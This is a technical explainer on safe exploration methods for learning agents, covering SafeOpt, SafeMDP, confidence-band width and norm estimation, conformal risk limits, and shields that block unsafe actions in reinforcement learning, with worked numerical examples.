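An expert who doesn't know enough to show an agent how to behave, through demonstrations or a fallback policy, can still be useful. A doctor may be unable to say which pattern of electrical stimulation would best help a patient with a spinal injury, but may know a few patterns that do no harm and that similar patterns have similar effects. An agent can then start with the harmless patterns and work outwards to similar ones.

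*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm built on these two pieces of knowledge. SafeOpt repeatedly chooses from a finite set of options, such as stimulation patterns or settings for a robot's controller. Each option x has an unknown value f(x), and trying it returns that value plus random noise. The algorithm looks for the option with the highest value, but every option it tries must have a value of at least h, the safety threshold. The expert supplies a starting set S₀ of options that meet the threshold and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the value can change between options. If two options are a distance d apart, their values differ by at most L × d.

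### One step outwards

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the agent tries an option from the starting set. The reading is 1.0 and the noise is at most 0.2, so the true value is at least 0.8. If the slope is at most 2, the value cannot fall below 0 within a distance of 0.8/2 = 0.4, and the agent can certify every option in that range as safe. It next tries an option 0.3 to the right and gets a reading of 1.4. The true value there is at least 1.2, so the agent can certify every option within 0.6 of that point. It can now justify trying an option 0.9 from where it started, although it has never been further than 0.3.

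But suppose the expert was wrong and the true slope can reach 4. After the first reading, the value at the edge of the certified region could be as low as 0.8 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.8, well below the threshold. With the right slope, the agent would have certified only the options within 0.2. Its reading and arithmetic were correct, so the error came entirely from the expert's slope, and nothing the agent had observed by then could have revealed it.

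SafeOpt follows the same logic but does not need a separate calculation for each reading. It models the unknown function as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions. The designers choose a kernel, a formula for how closely the values of two options are related. Given the readings so far, the process then provides a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ for every option. The standard deviation is small near options the agent has tried and grows with distance from them. The algorithm draws a confidence band from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β sets the width, and keeps only the values that have stayed inside every band so far. The lowest remaining value for option x at step t is l_t(x), and the highest is u_t(x). The safe set then grows by the rule

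S_t = ⋃_{x ∈ S_{t−1}} { x′ : l_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h }.

An option x′ joins the safe set if some option x already in it has a lower bound high enough to cover the worst possible drop from x to x′.

The set never shrinks, because the bounds can only tighten. The algorithm therefore assumes throughout that the expert's starting set is safe. It begins with a lower bound of h for every option in S₀, whatever the model predicts, and has no rule for removing one that turns out to be unsafe. A person watching the readings could stop the run, but until then the algorithm would treat the option as available.

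### Choosing what to try

An agent that only tried the most promising certified option could leave most of the safe region undiscovered. SafeOpt therefore picks out two kinds of option from its safe set. A potential maximiser might be the best option, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set. A potential expander might enlarge the set, because the agent could certify a new option as safe if the expander's value were as high as its upper bound. SafeOpt tries whichever option in either group has the widest confidence band.

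Sui and colleagues compared this rule with a simpler one that always takes the certified option with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, each with 100 starting points, the simpler rule did worse on average. It sometimes got stuck because it ignored the options that could have expanded the certified set, which were at the border and had values only slightly above the threshold.

A theorem guarantees SafeOpt's safety and performance if the starting set is safe, L is a true limit on the slope, the noise is bounded and the band is wide enough. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never tries an unsafe option and, after a finite number of trials, identifies an option whose value is within ε of the best it could safely reach. The designers choose δ and ε. The proof divides the run into stages during which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage,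 trials narrow the bands of the potential expanders. Once these bands are all narrower than ε, either the next trial enlarges the set or the algorithm has already certified everything it could at that accuracy.

The best reachable option may be much worse than the best option. If two safe regions lie on either side of an unsafe valley and the expert's starting set is in one of them, the agent will never certify the other. A shallow dip can also stop it. Suppose the options are dial settings spaced 0.1 apart, the threshold is 0 and L is 2. To certify the next setting, the agent needs a lower bound of at least 0.2 at the current one. If the true value at the border is 0.15, the next setting could be perfectly safe, but the agent can't prove it no matter how many readings it takes at the border. An expert who knows of a second safe region can fix this by adding one of its options to the starting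 set.

The original tests on real data used recordings, so nobody was at risk. In one, the agent chose stimulation patterns from a record of 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, with muscle response as the value. In another, it recommended films to people who had already rated them, and a rating below the overall average counted as unsafe. For one user, the expert knowledge consisted of a single film, *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given top marks. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule recommended an unsafe film on its fourth attempt. SafeOpt very rarely recommended an unsafe film, which could happen because film ratings do not have to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

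### When the agent has to travel

SafeOpt can jump from any certified option to any other, but a rover exploring a crater has to drive between locations. The crater floor may be level and harmless, but the rover will be trapped there if every slope out is too steep to climb.

The return-home rule of Moldovan and Abbeel covers this case because it applies to whole policies rather than individual states. They gave an example to show that a list of safe states cannot replace such a rule when outcomes are partly random, since a safe policy and an unsafe one may take the same action in the same state. If an agent has a 5% chance of falling each time it crosses a bridge, and the required probability of return is 0.8, a trip with four crossings is acceptable, because 0.95⁴ is about 0.81, but a trip with five is not. The bridge therefore can't be classified as safe or unsafe without considering how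 many times the agent will cross it.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists under this rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It replaces all the possible worlds with their average and subtracts a penalty wherever the worlds differ in what an action does. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and a certain step leads home in one and to a dead end in the other. The true probability of getting home is 0.5, as it is in the average world, but the algorithm subtracts a penalty of 0.5 and counts the chance as zero. Any policy that passes the stricter test is safe under the agent's beliefs, but the test also rules out some safe policies.

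*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* takes a simpler route by assuming that the designers know exactly where every action leads and that chance plays no part. What they don't know is which states are safe. The bridge problem then disappears, since a known action has the same result every time, and the agent can go back to keeping a list of states. The paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the list only if it meets three conditions:

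- The state is safe according to SafeOpt's rule, because a nearby state on the list has a high enough lower bound.
- The agent can reach it in one step from a state already on the list.
- From there, the agent can get back to the old list by a path that passes only through states that satisfy the first condition.

The return path can be any length, and the agent need not have travelled it before. A rover may therefore drive onto a crater floor because it infers from nearby terrain that an exit it has never used is safe. If the expert's slope limit is too low, the agent can be wrong about both the new state and its way out.

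At each round, SafeMDP picks the potential expander it is least certain about and travels there by the shortest path through certified states. The expert's starting set must let the agent move between any two of its states without leaving the set, though a single safe state where the agent can stay put is enough. Given such a set and the usual smoothness conditions, the paper proves that with high probability the agent explores everything it can safely reach, to within its measurement accuracy, and never enters an unsafe state or gets stuck. SafeMDP also needs much less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method because it handles what is safe separately from where the agent can go. However, SafeMDP assumes that the map of transitions is correct, and shields, the subject of the next section, depend on a similar assumption.

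### How wide the band must be

The safety guarantees of SafeOpt and SafeMDP hold only if the true function stays inside their confidence bands at every option and every step. How wide the bands must be depends on how complicated the function is. SOOPER relies on similar bands around its model of the dynamics.

The theory measures a function's complexity by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions that can be built from the chosen kernel. The norm is high when a function changes a lot between options that the kernel treats as similar. For example, suppose the kernel assigns a correlation of 0.9 to the values of two options. A function that equals 1 at both can have a norm as low as about 1.03, while one that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second must have a norm of at least 4.47. Whoever sets up the algorithm has to supply an upper bound B on this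 norm before the first trial, so B is another piece of human prior knowledge, though a much less intuitive one than a list of safe settings.

The original paper gave a formula for a sufficient width, β² = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), in which B bounds the square of the norm and γ measures how much t readings could reveal about the function. The constants are so large that on the tenth trial, with δ at 1% and γ at only 1, the band would extend more than 300 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. An agent with a band that wide would learn almost nothing in a realistic number of trials. Later researchers proved much tighter formulas, but people using SafeOpt on real machines had already adopted a rule of thumb, which was to fix the width at a small number. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause fixed it at 2 when they tuned a flying robot's controller in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors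 with Gaussian Processes* (2015). The SafeMDP experiments also used 2, and other groups chose 3 or 4.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, knew of no implementation that had used a theoretically valid band width, which the algorithm's safety guarantee requires. To test the rule-of-thumb width of 2, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked whether the band contained the whole function. On average, it failed to do so for 2,727 of a function's 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the rule of thumb worked well for some functions and very badly for others.

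A function can leave the band without the agent ever trying an unsafe option, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. With a width of 2, it tried at least one unsafe option in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the function where it did worst. When they used a modern formula for the width but gave it a norm bound of 2.5 instead of the true 10, the worst function had 1,338 unsafe runs. With the correct bound, no function had any unsafe runs.

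These counts come from the worst of the 100 functions. The averages are much lower, at 3.95% of runs for the rule of thumb and 0.859% for the wrong norm, and the second is below the 1% failure rate the researchers had specified. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function, not to the average, and an engineer with one machine cannot know beforehand whether its function is a bad one. The functions were synthetic and had a single adjustable setting, so the percentages do not carry over to any particular robot. The results do show that an error in B alone is enough to cause failures, since everything else in that experiment was correct.

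### Why not simply be cautious?

An engineer who doesn't know the norm could choose a very high bound. This protects against unsafe trials, but it can stop the agent from exploring at all.

In the modern formula, β is at least as large as B. Suppose the threshold is 0, the slope is at most 2, and one reading has left a standard deviation of 0.1 around a predicted value of 1.5. If B is 10, the band extends at least 1.0 below the prediction, so the lower bound is at most 0.5 and the agent can certify options up to 0.25 away. If B is 20, the band extends at least 2.0 below the prediction, so the lower bound is below the threshold and the agent can certify nothing new. The agent can repeat the same trial, but it needs about four readings to halve the standard deviation and get back to where it would have been with the lower B. Trials on a physical machine take time and cause wear, so the agent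 may run out of them before it can try a new option.

In the experiments of Fiedler and colleagues, where each run had 20 trials, SafeOpt failed to get started in 30.40% of runs even with the correct bound, and in 68.34% with double that bound. The researchers scored each run by how much of the distance from the safety threshold to the best possible value its final choice covered. The average score was 82.45% with the correct bound and 76.69% with the doubled one. The rule of thumb averaged 88.75%, which helps to explain why people use it.

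The engineer also can't find the right width by trial and error. If the band is too narrow, the evidence will be an unsafe trial, which the width was supposed to prevent. A run with no violations doesn't show that the width was right either, because it may not have tested the points where the band was wrong.

### Relying on the slope alone

The remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose is to stop using the Gaussian process for safety. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), certifies new options with the calculation from the start of this section. If the last trial was at x and gave a reading y, and the noise is never larger than E, the agent adds every option x′ for which

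y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The agent still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified option to try next, but errors in the model only make exploration less efficient. Engineers can therefore adjust β freely, even during a run. If the starting set is safe and L and E are true limits, the agent never tries an unsafe option, whereas SafeOpt guarantees this only with high probability.

In the same experiments, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in only 0.018% of them and reached an average score of 90.90%, making it both safer and more effective than the rule of thumb. But the researchers had calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so the experiments show how well the method works when the expert is right. There is also no proof that LoSBO will eventually explore everything it safely could. The researchers suspect that it fails to do so on some unusual functions, though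 they did not come across one.

The noise limit, E, needs as much care as the slope. Many instruments have errors that follow a bell curve, so no limit covers every possible error. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the engineer sets E at 0.2, each reading has about a 2.3% chance of being too high by more than E. Over 20 trials, the chance of at least one such reading is about 37%. Not every such reading leads to an unsafe trial, but the guarantee of safety is no longer absolute. Fiedler and colleagues recommend doubling E in some cases to reduce false alarms. An option exactly at the threshold is safe, but noise will often push its reading below the threshold, and an operator who sees this may make an expensive emergency stop. A larger E keeps the agent away from such options.

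The choice between these methods matters in control engineering because engineers often tune a controller while it is running the real machine, and some settings would make the machine unstable. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that nobody can currently derive a bound on the RKHS norm from the knowledge engineers normally have, so SafeOpt-type algorithms that need this bound cannot be relied on to be safe in practice. By contrast, engineers already work with limits on the slope, which bound how sensitive performance is to a setting, and can sometimes get them from the physics of the machine or a detailed simulation. The paper leaves practitioners to judge whether each limit is trustworthy.

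This is a good argument about which questions to put to an expert, since people are more likely to answer correctly when they understand the question. But the answer may still be hard to find. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the slope and noise limits are usually unknown too, and that estimating a slope from data is about as hard as estimating a norm. Estimating the slope on the machine would also require trials, and those trials would have to be safe.

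One of their examples shows how bad the problem can be near the edge of stability. A system's state is multiplied by a at every step. If a is 0.9999, a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. Raising a by just 0.0002, to 1.0001, makes the disturbance grow to about 22,000 instead. A slope limit high enough to cover that change would let the agent move only a tiny distance at a time, and a lower limit might let it cross into instability. In control problems, the function is often steepest where the safe region ends.

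### Estimating the norm from data

If nobody can supply the norm, the agent might be able to estimate it. The norm of the Gaussian process's prediction is usually too low an estimate. With few readings, the predicted curve is smoother than the real one, so the agent would be overconfident when it had the least data.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) gets round this by generating many random functions that all fit the readings so far but differ elsewhere. It calculates the norm of each, takes the average and adds a margin for sampling error. The result is an upper bound on the true norm with a chosen probability, provided that the true function's norm is no higher than the average over infinitely many such random functions. The algorithm also makes separate estimates for smaller regions around the options it has tried, so that sharp variation in an unsafe region the agent will never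 enter need not slow exploration where the function is smooth.

The 2025 paper improves the estimate and, unlike the earlier one, proves that the whole algorithm is safe. The algorithm ranks the random functions by norm, sets aside a limited number with the highest norms and uses the next-highest norm as its bound. With 1,000 random functions and the settings in the paper's experiments, it can set aside slightly fewer than 80. At those settings, the theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, that a run has at least a 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, probability of containing no unsafe trial. This is a weak guarantee for a machine that one bad trial could wreck, but the designers can choose stricter settings, which slow exploration.

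The theorem also replaces the old assumption with a new one, that the norm of the true function behaves like one more random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the function, since nobody can sample from the process that produced it. They tested the estimate on 200 functions, and it was too low for only two, well within the permitted rate. But the test functions were random sums of kernel functions, as were the generated functions used to make the estimate. This made the test favourable to the assumption, which might not hold as well for a real machine.

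Their other experiments show more about what happens in practice. On a synthetic function with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when given a norm of 1 and did not find the best option in the available trials when given 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found it. The researchers then took policies trained in six simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and controlling a four-legged robot, changed the physics, and had each algorithm try to adjust the policies safely. With a low norm, SafeOpt often broke the limit, which in the landing task meant a crash. With a high norm, it mostly explored very little or stopped early. The new algorithm improved the reward in all six tasks without a violation. It also tuned two settings of a controller that balances a real pendulum, and all 30 trials were safe. In every case, the expert still had to provide the kernel and a safe starting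 point.

### Accepting a fixed share of unsafe trials

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, allow some unsafe trials so that they need no assumption about how smooth or complicated the safety function is. The designers choose a rate α, and the algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, guarantees that the share of unsafe trials will not exceed it. The algorithm widens or narrows the confidence band as results come in, using a technique from online conformal prediction, which corrects a model's stated uncertainty using feedback on its past errors.

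The algorithm keeps a running score that rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one. The higher the score, the wider the band. If the score reaches 1, the band becomes infinitely wide, and the agent can use only options from the expert's starting set until the score drops.

Suppose there are 50 trials and α is 0.3, so that up to 15 may be unsafe. With a starting score of 0 and an update rate of 2, which the researchers used in their simulations, an unsafe trial adds about 1.45 to the score and a safe one subtracts about 0.55. At a score of 0 the band has no width, so the agent relies on its prediction alone. If its first trial is unsafe, the score rises to 1.45 and the agent has to return to the starting set. One safe trial there lowers the score to 0.90, and the agent can explore again, but with a margin of about 1.6 standard deviations. The agent cannot keep making unsafe trials,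 however badly the model fits the real function, because those trials raise the score and a high score forces it back to the starting set.

In simulations where the kernel was wrong, more than 30% of SafeOpt's trials were unsafe for much of the run, although it is designed to allow none. SAFE-BOCP stayed below its 30% limit throughout and ended with a slightly better option. When the kernel and the norm bound were both right, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials, so SAFE-BOCP's advantage is in cases where the human knowledge is wrong.

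The agent still needs some human knowledge. It retreats to the expert's starting set whenever it has made too many mistakes, so the guarantee fails if that set is unsafe. The agent must also learn after each trial whether that trial was safe. If the readings are noisy, the designers must know how likely large errors are, and the algorithm then counts any reading too close to the threshold as unsafe. The limit holds only with a chosen probability.

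The method suits problems in which an unsafe trial is tolerable, such as recommending a film that someone dislikes. It counts all unsafe trials equally, however bad they are, and it can learn from one only if the agent survives to try again. Even a limit of 2% allows one unsafe trial in 50, which for a helicopter could be a crash that destroys it.

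## Shields that block actions using a model and a rule

People who cannot demonstrate a task or list its safe settings may still know what must never happen and how the world could respond to the agent's actions. A shield uses this knowledge to block unsafe actions. Engineers write the forbidden outcomes as a formal rule and model the parts of the world relevant to it. A computer then works out which actions are safe in each state, and the agent can explore freely among them.

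Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the idea with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to learn to keep energy use low, but nobody knows how the energy needed to keep the water hot depends on the water level. The engineers therefore can't write a good policy, but they know enough to say which valve movements are safe.

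Suppose the tank holds 93 litres and the agent opens the valve. In the three seconds before the agent can close it, at most 6 litres flow in and none may flow out, so the level reaches 99 litres at worst. From 94 litres the level could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank holding 3. An alarm at 99 litres would be less useful, since the valve might have to stay open for another two seconds.

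Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Shielding suits rules that a definite event can break. "The drone must eventually arrive" is harder to enforce, because there is no moment when the drone has failed for good. A shield can still stop the drone from draining its battery before it arrives.

### Searching backwards from the accident

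The computation treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. At each turn the agent picks an action, and the environment picks any response that the model allows, as if it were trying to cause an accident. The computer searches backwards from the accidents:

1. It marks every state that breaks the rule as dangerous.
2. It looks for states where, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads to a dangerous state, and marks those as well.
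3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing left to mark.

In any unmarked state, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in unmarked states however the environment responds. The shield permits all such actions and blocks the rest. The search takes time proportional to the size of the game, and the water tank game has 602 states.

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) apply the search to a drone that delivers packages on a grid where some cells contain buildings. In one cell beside a building, the drone can fly north or east, but a southwest wind could push it into the building either way, so the cell is dangerous even before a collision. Later rounds of the search find cells from which the wind can force a collision in two or three steps.

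In one of the simulations, the drone shared the grid with a second drone, which the model represented as actively trying to hit it. The shielded agent never collided, and it learned to deliver the package in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed, because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the second drone.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule if the environment does only what the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, given what the model leaves open. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice would reliably prevent. The real environment may be less dangerous than that one. For example, a shield of this type stops an agent from passing between two buildings if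 any gust could cause a collision there, however rare such a gust is.

The model can therefore be crude and include responses that never happen, but it must be conservative, meaning that it includes every response that can happen. If the inflow can reach 3 litres a second and the model leaves this out, the shield would permit opening the valve at 93 litres, which could bring the level to 102.

When the sensors reveal such an error in the model, a shield built this way also stops protecting the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues set up the game so that the agent wins automatically once the environment does something the model excludes, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. From then on the shield permits every action, so the engineers would need a separate alarm or fallback for that case.

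### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

With a pre-shield, the agent always carries out its own choice, so it learns from its actions in the usual way. The learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions, and versions of several common algorithms can. A post-shield works with almost any algorithm and can be added to a finished policy that was trained without a shield, but it can interfere with learning if the agent is still being trained.

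Suppose the drone chooses east, the post-shield sends it north instead, and the drone earns a reward. If the learning algorithm credits east, the agent learns to choose east where flying east may cause a crash. This does no harm while the shield is running, but it could destroy the drone if someone later removes the shield. The algorithm could instead credit north and punish east. This discourages the unsafe choice, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still make that choice. Under either scheme, the shield has to stay in place after training.

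Replacing actions can also slow exploration, since the agent keeps doing things it did not choose. To reduce this problem, the agent can rank several actions and the shield can pick the first safe one. In a small grid world with a moving opponent, an agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe choices found the best route, while agents that named only one action or received punishments ended up with worse routes.

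Neither kind of shield stops a learning algorithm from converging, as long as the shield's corrections stay the same throughout training. This is because the agent is then learning in another MDP, formed by the environment and the shield together.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The shielded agents obeyed the rules and did at least as well as unshielded ones, usually learning faster. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Each shield took two seconds or less to compute, apart from the *Seaquest* shield, for which they give no time. The problems were small, though, and the grid-world models were exact, so the experiments show the benefit of a shield when the human knowledge is right.

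### Allowing a little risk

Worst-case reasoning may leave no safe action when an accident can't be ruled out. For example, if a sensor might fail at any moment, worst-case reasoning has to account for it failing at the worst time, and every action may then be unsafe. A probabilistic shield instead uses estimates of how likely each of the environment's responses is.

Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability of breaking the rule within h steps that the agent can achieve from state s. If s already breaks the rule, x is 1. If s is safe and no steps remain, x is 0. Otherwise

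x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The risk of a particular action is the sum for that action, and the shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards.

The horizon h is needed because even a tiny risk becomes nearly certain to cause harm if the agent takes it often enough. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting h to the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery. The designers also need a fallback for states where every action's risk exceeds the threshold, such as landing the drone or taking the least risky action.

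They tested this version on a grid where the wind in each cell had a 5% chance of displacing the drone, and compared thresholds of 0, 3% and 5% over a horizon of 20 steps. An unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. The agent with a threshold of 0 flew all the way round the buildings. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, the agent flew between them but kept slightly further from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent or the one with a threshold of 0. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations, as expected, but in this task forbidding all risk ruled out a useful route.

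*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used a threshold relative to the safest action available. Its shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no higher than the risk of the safest action. With δ at 0.5, the agent may take actions with up to twice the risk of the safest one, which means up to 4% if the safest action has a 2% risk and up to 80% if it has a 40% risk. The agent always has at least one permitted action, but the shield tolerates the most risk in the most dangerous states.

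They tested the shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, using a model of the ghosts' behaviour that they had estimated by watching ghosts in small mazes. The shield looked ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, it raised the share of training games that the agent won from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose from 4% to 40%, and with three, from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, though the shield raised its average score. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the agent.

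In a simulated warehouse where a forklift had to avoid other vehicles, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. Both tests used simple agents trained for only 300 episodes, so a stronger learner might gain less from the same shield.

### If the wind is stronger than the model

Suppose the drone's model puts the chance of wind pushing it into a building at 5% per pass, and the shield blocks moves with a risk above 10%. The shield permits the pass. If the true chance is 20%, the shield is permitting twice the intended maximum risk. Over ten passes, the probability of at least one collision is 89%, compared with the 40% designers would calculate from the model. A shield computed before the first flight can't detect this error, so it will keep permitting the move even after a crash unless someone corrects the model.

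If the model estimates the risk at 20% when it is really 5%, the shield blocks an acceptable move, and the drone's own flights will not reveal the error.

The shield can also fail because it receives the wrong state for the agent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that computes a shield and connects it to standard learning programs. The user must supply a model, a rule, a threshold and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. If a camera misses a building, this function reports an empty cell, and the shield looks up the risk for the wrong state. Könighofer and colleagues similarly warn that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked as collisions but cannot make a vision system recognise an object correctly. People can also introduce a separate error by writing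 the wrong rule.

Pranger and Könighofer consider building the model the main remaining requirement for using a shield, now that software can do most of the other work. Building a model takes skill in formal modelling languages, which many people who train learning agents don't have, and judgement about which details are safe to leave out.

### Small risks that add up

A probabilistic shield can let an agent exceed the risk limit even when the model is exactly right. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a small MDP in which the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%. At each step the agent can take action A or a riskier action B, and it stays within the limit only if it takes B at most once.

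Suppose A is harmless and B has an 8% chance of causing an accident each time. Before the first step, the shield calculates that taking B and then playing safe carries an 8% risk, which is below its 10% limit, so it permits B. If nothing goes wrong, it repeats the calculation before each later step and permits B again. An agent that takes B all four times has a 28% chance of an accident, even though the shield approved every step. Moldovan and Abbeel's bridge has the same problem.

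The shield could forbid B altogether, but in other problems that would leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist. It could instead track the risks the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues observe that such methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they count past risks even when the agent came through unharmed. They therefore keep the step-by-step rule and accept that the total risk may exceed the limit.

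Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total probability of breaking the rule by giving the agent a risk budget that it carries from step to step. The budget starts at the largest acceptable probability. Whenever the agent acts, it assigns a new budget to each state that might come next. A state that breaks the rule gets a budget of 1, and any other state must get at least the risk that the agent cannot avoid from there. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget.

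In the example, the agent starts with 0.10. If it takes B, there is an 8% chance of an accident, which counts as 1, and a 92% chance of carrying on with some new budget v. The shield requires

0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × v ≤ 0.10,

so v can be at most about 0.022. This is too little for another B, which needs 0.08. The agent could still choose at random and take B with a probability of about 27%, because 27% of 0.08 is about 0.022. If it did so once and then kept to A, its total risk would be 10%.

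The proof relies on the average budget never rising. Every accident has a budget of 1, so the probability of an accident cannot exceed the budget the agent started with. A limit on the whole mission has to restrict later risks somehow, so an agent that survives B loses some freedom, which is Könighofer and colleagues' objection. The budget still lets the agent decide where to take its risks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that their shield does not rule out any policy that satisfies the limit, as long as the shield uses the exact minimum risks in the model.

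### Intervals in place of single estimates

Suppose the designers estimated the 5% in the drone's model from 20 trial flights past the building, one of which ended in a collision. If the true collision risk were 20%, they would still see one collision or none in about 7% of such 20-flight trials, and a shield that relied on the estimate would wrongly permit the move.

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead uses an interval for each unknown probability and assumes the worst values in those intervals. One collision in 20 flights gives a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 24.9%, so with a limit of 10% the shield blocks the move. Ten collisions in 200 flights give the same estimate of 5%, but the interval narrows to between about 2.4% and 9.0%, so the shield can permit the move.

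In a full model, the intervals must be wider because they all have to be right at once. If 200 trials of a move never end in a collision, the upper limit on its collision probability, considered alone, is 1.8%. If the model has 1,000 such probabilities and the designers want 95% confidence in all of them together, the upper limit rises to 5.2%.

With 95% confidence, the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. If they do, every policy the shield permits keeps the total probability of breaking the rule within the chosen limit, during learning and afterwards. More data narrows the intervals, so the shield can become less strict without losing this guarantee.

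But data alone cannot show that an event is impossible. Even if the drone has never drifted two cells in a thousand flights, it may do so on the next one. So the designers must tell the program either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability of any possible transition. If they know that this minimum is 1%, the chance of missing such a transition in a thousand trials is about one in 23,000. If the real minimum is lower than they believe, the program may leave out a dangerous transition.

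Collecting the data is also a problem, since ten collisions are a lot to accept in exchange for permission to fly past a building. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the designers have a simulator in which they can try every action in every state. The guarantee then applies to the simulator, and it extends to the real drone only if both have the same safety-relevant probabilities.

They tested the method on two versions each of three simulated tasks:

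- In media streaming, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty. In one version it must not use the faster download setting too often, and in the other it must keep a danger counter below a limit.
- In a 15 × 15 gridworld, the agent seeks coloured goals while avoiding bombs, and it slips in a random direction on 10% of its moves. In the second version it may touch a bomb but must then reach a medic in time.
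- In *Pacman*, the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. In the second version its own moves sometimes go wrong.

The researchers gave the program between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. They compared their robust shields with one that used the same risk budgets but treated the estimated probabilities as exact. This second shield often earned high rewards, but it frequently failed to meet the safety limit with small and moderate samples. The robust shields met the limit wherever the researchers could build them.

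With few samples, the agents stayed well within the limit but earned less reward. In the slippery version of *Pacman*, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. With more data, the rewards approached those earned with a shield that used the true probabilities.

The tests are better evidence about the point-estimate shields than about strict safety limits, where confidence has to come from the theorem. In four of the six tasks, the limit allowed the agent to break the rule in half of its episodes. The strictest limit was 1%, but the researchers measured safety on 15 episodes at a time and averaged over three runs. An agent that broke the rule in 5% of episodes would complete 15 episodes without a violation 46% of the time.

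### Building the shield while the agent explores

Without a simulator or past data, the agent has to gather the information for its shield by acting. In dynamic shielding, the designers supply only the rule, and a program learns the model alongside the agent. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) record what follows each sequence of actions and treat two situations as the same if the same actions have had the same results in both for long enough. After one crash, the shield can then block the same action in situations that look similar.

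The shield treats untried actions as safe, because blocking them would prevent the agent from learning anything. The agent may therefore have to break the rule in one situation before the shield can protect it in similar ones. Waga and colleagues prove that the agent is safe once the learned model covers everything the real system can do. They argue that the model will eventually do so if the agent keeps exploring the permitted actions in long enough episodes, but this does not help if an early violation destroys the agent.

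Dynamic shielding reduced the number of training episodes with violations in all seven simulated tasks. Compared with ordinary learning, the reduction was about 77% in car racing but only about 20% in a gridworld with another robot. The final policies were usually as good or better, but in two tasks they were worse, probably because the shield had wrongly grouped useful actions with harmful ones. In the gridworld, the share of safe episodes in the final tests fell from 80% to 73%.

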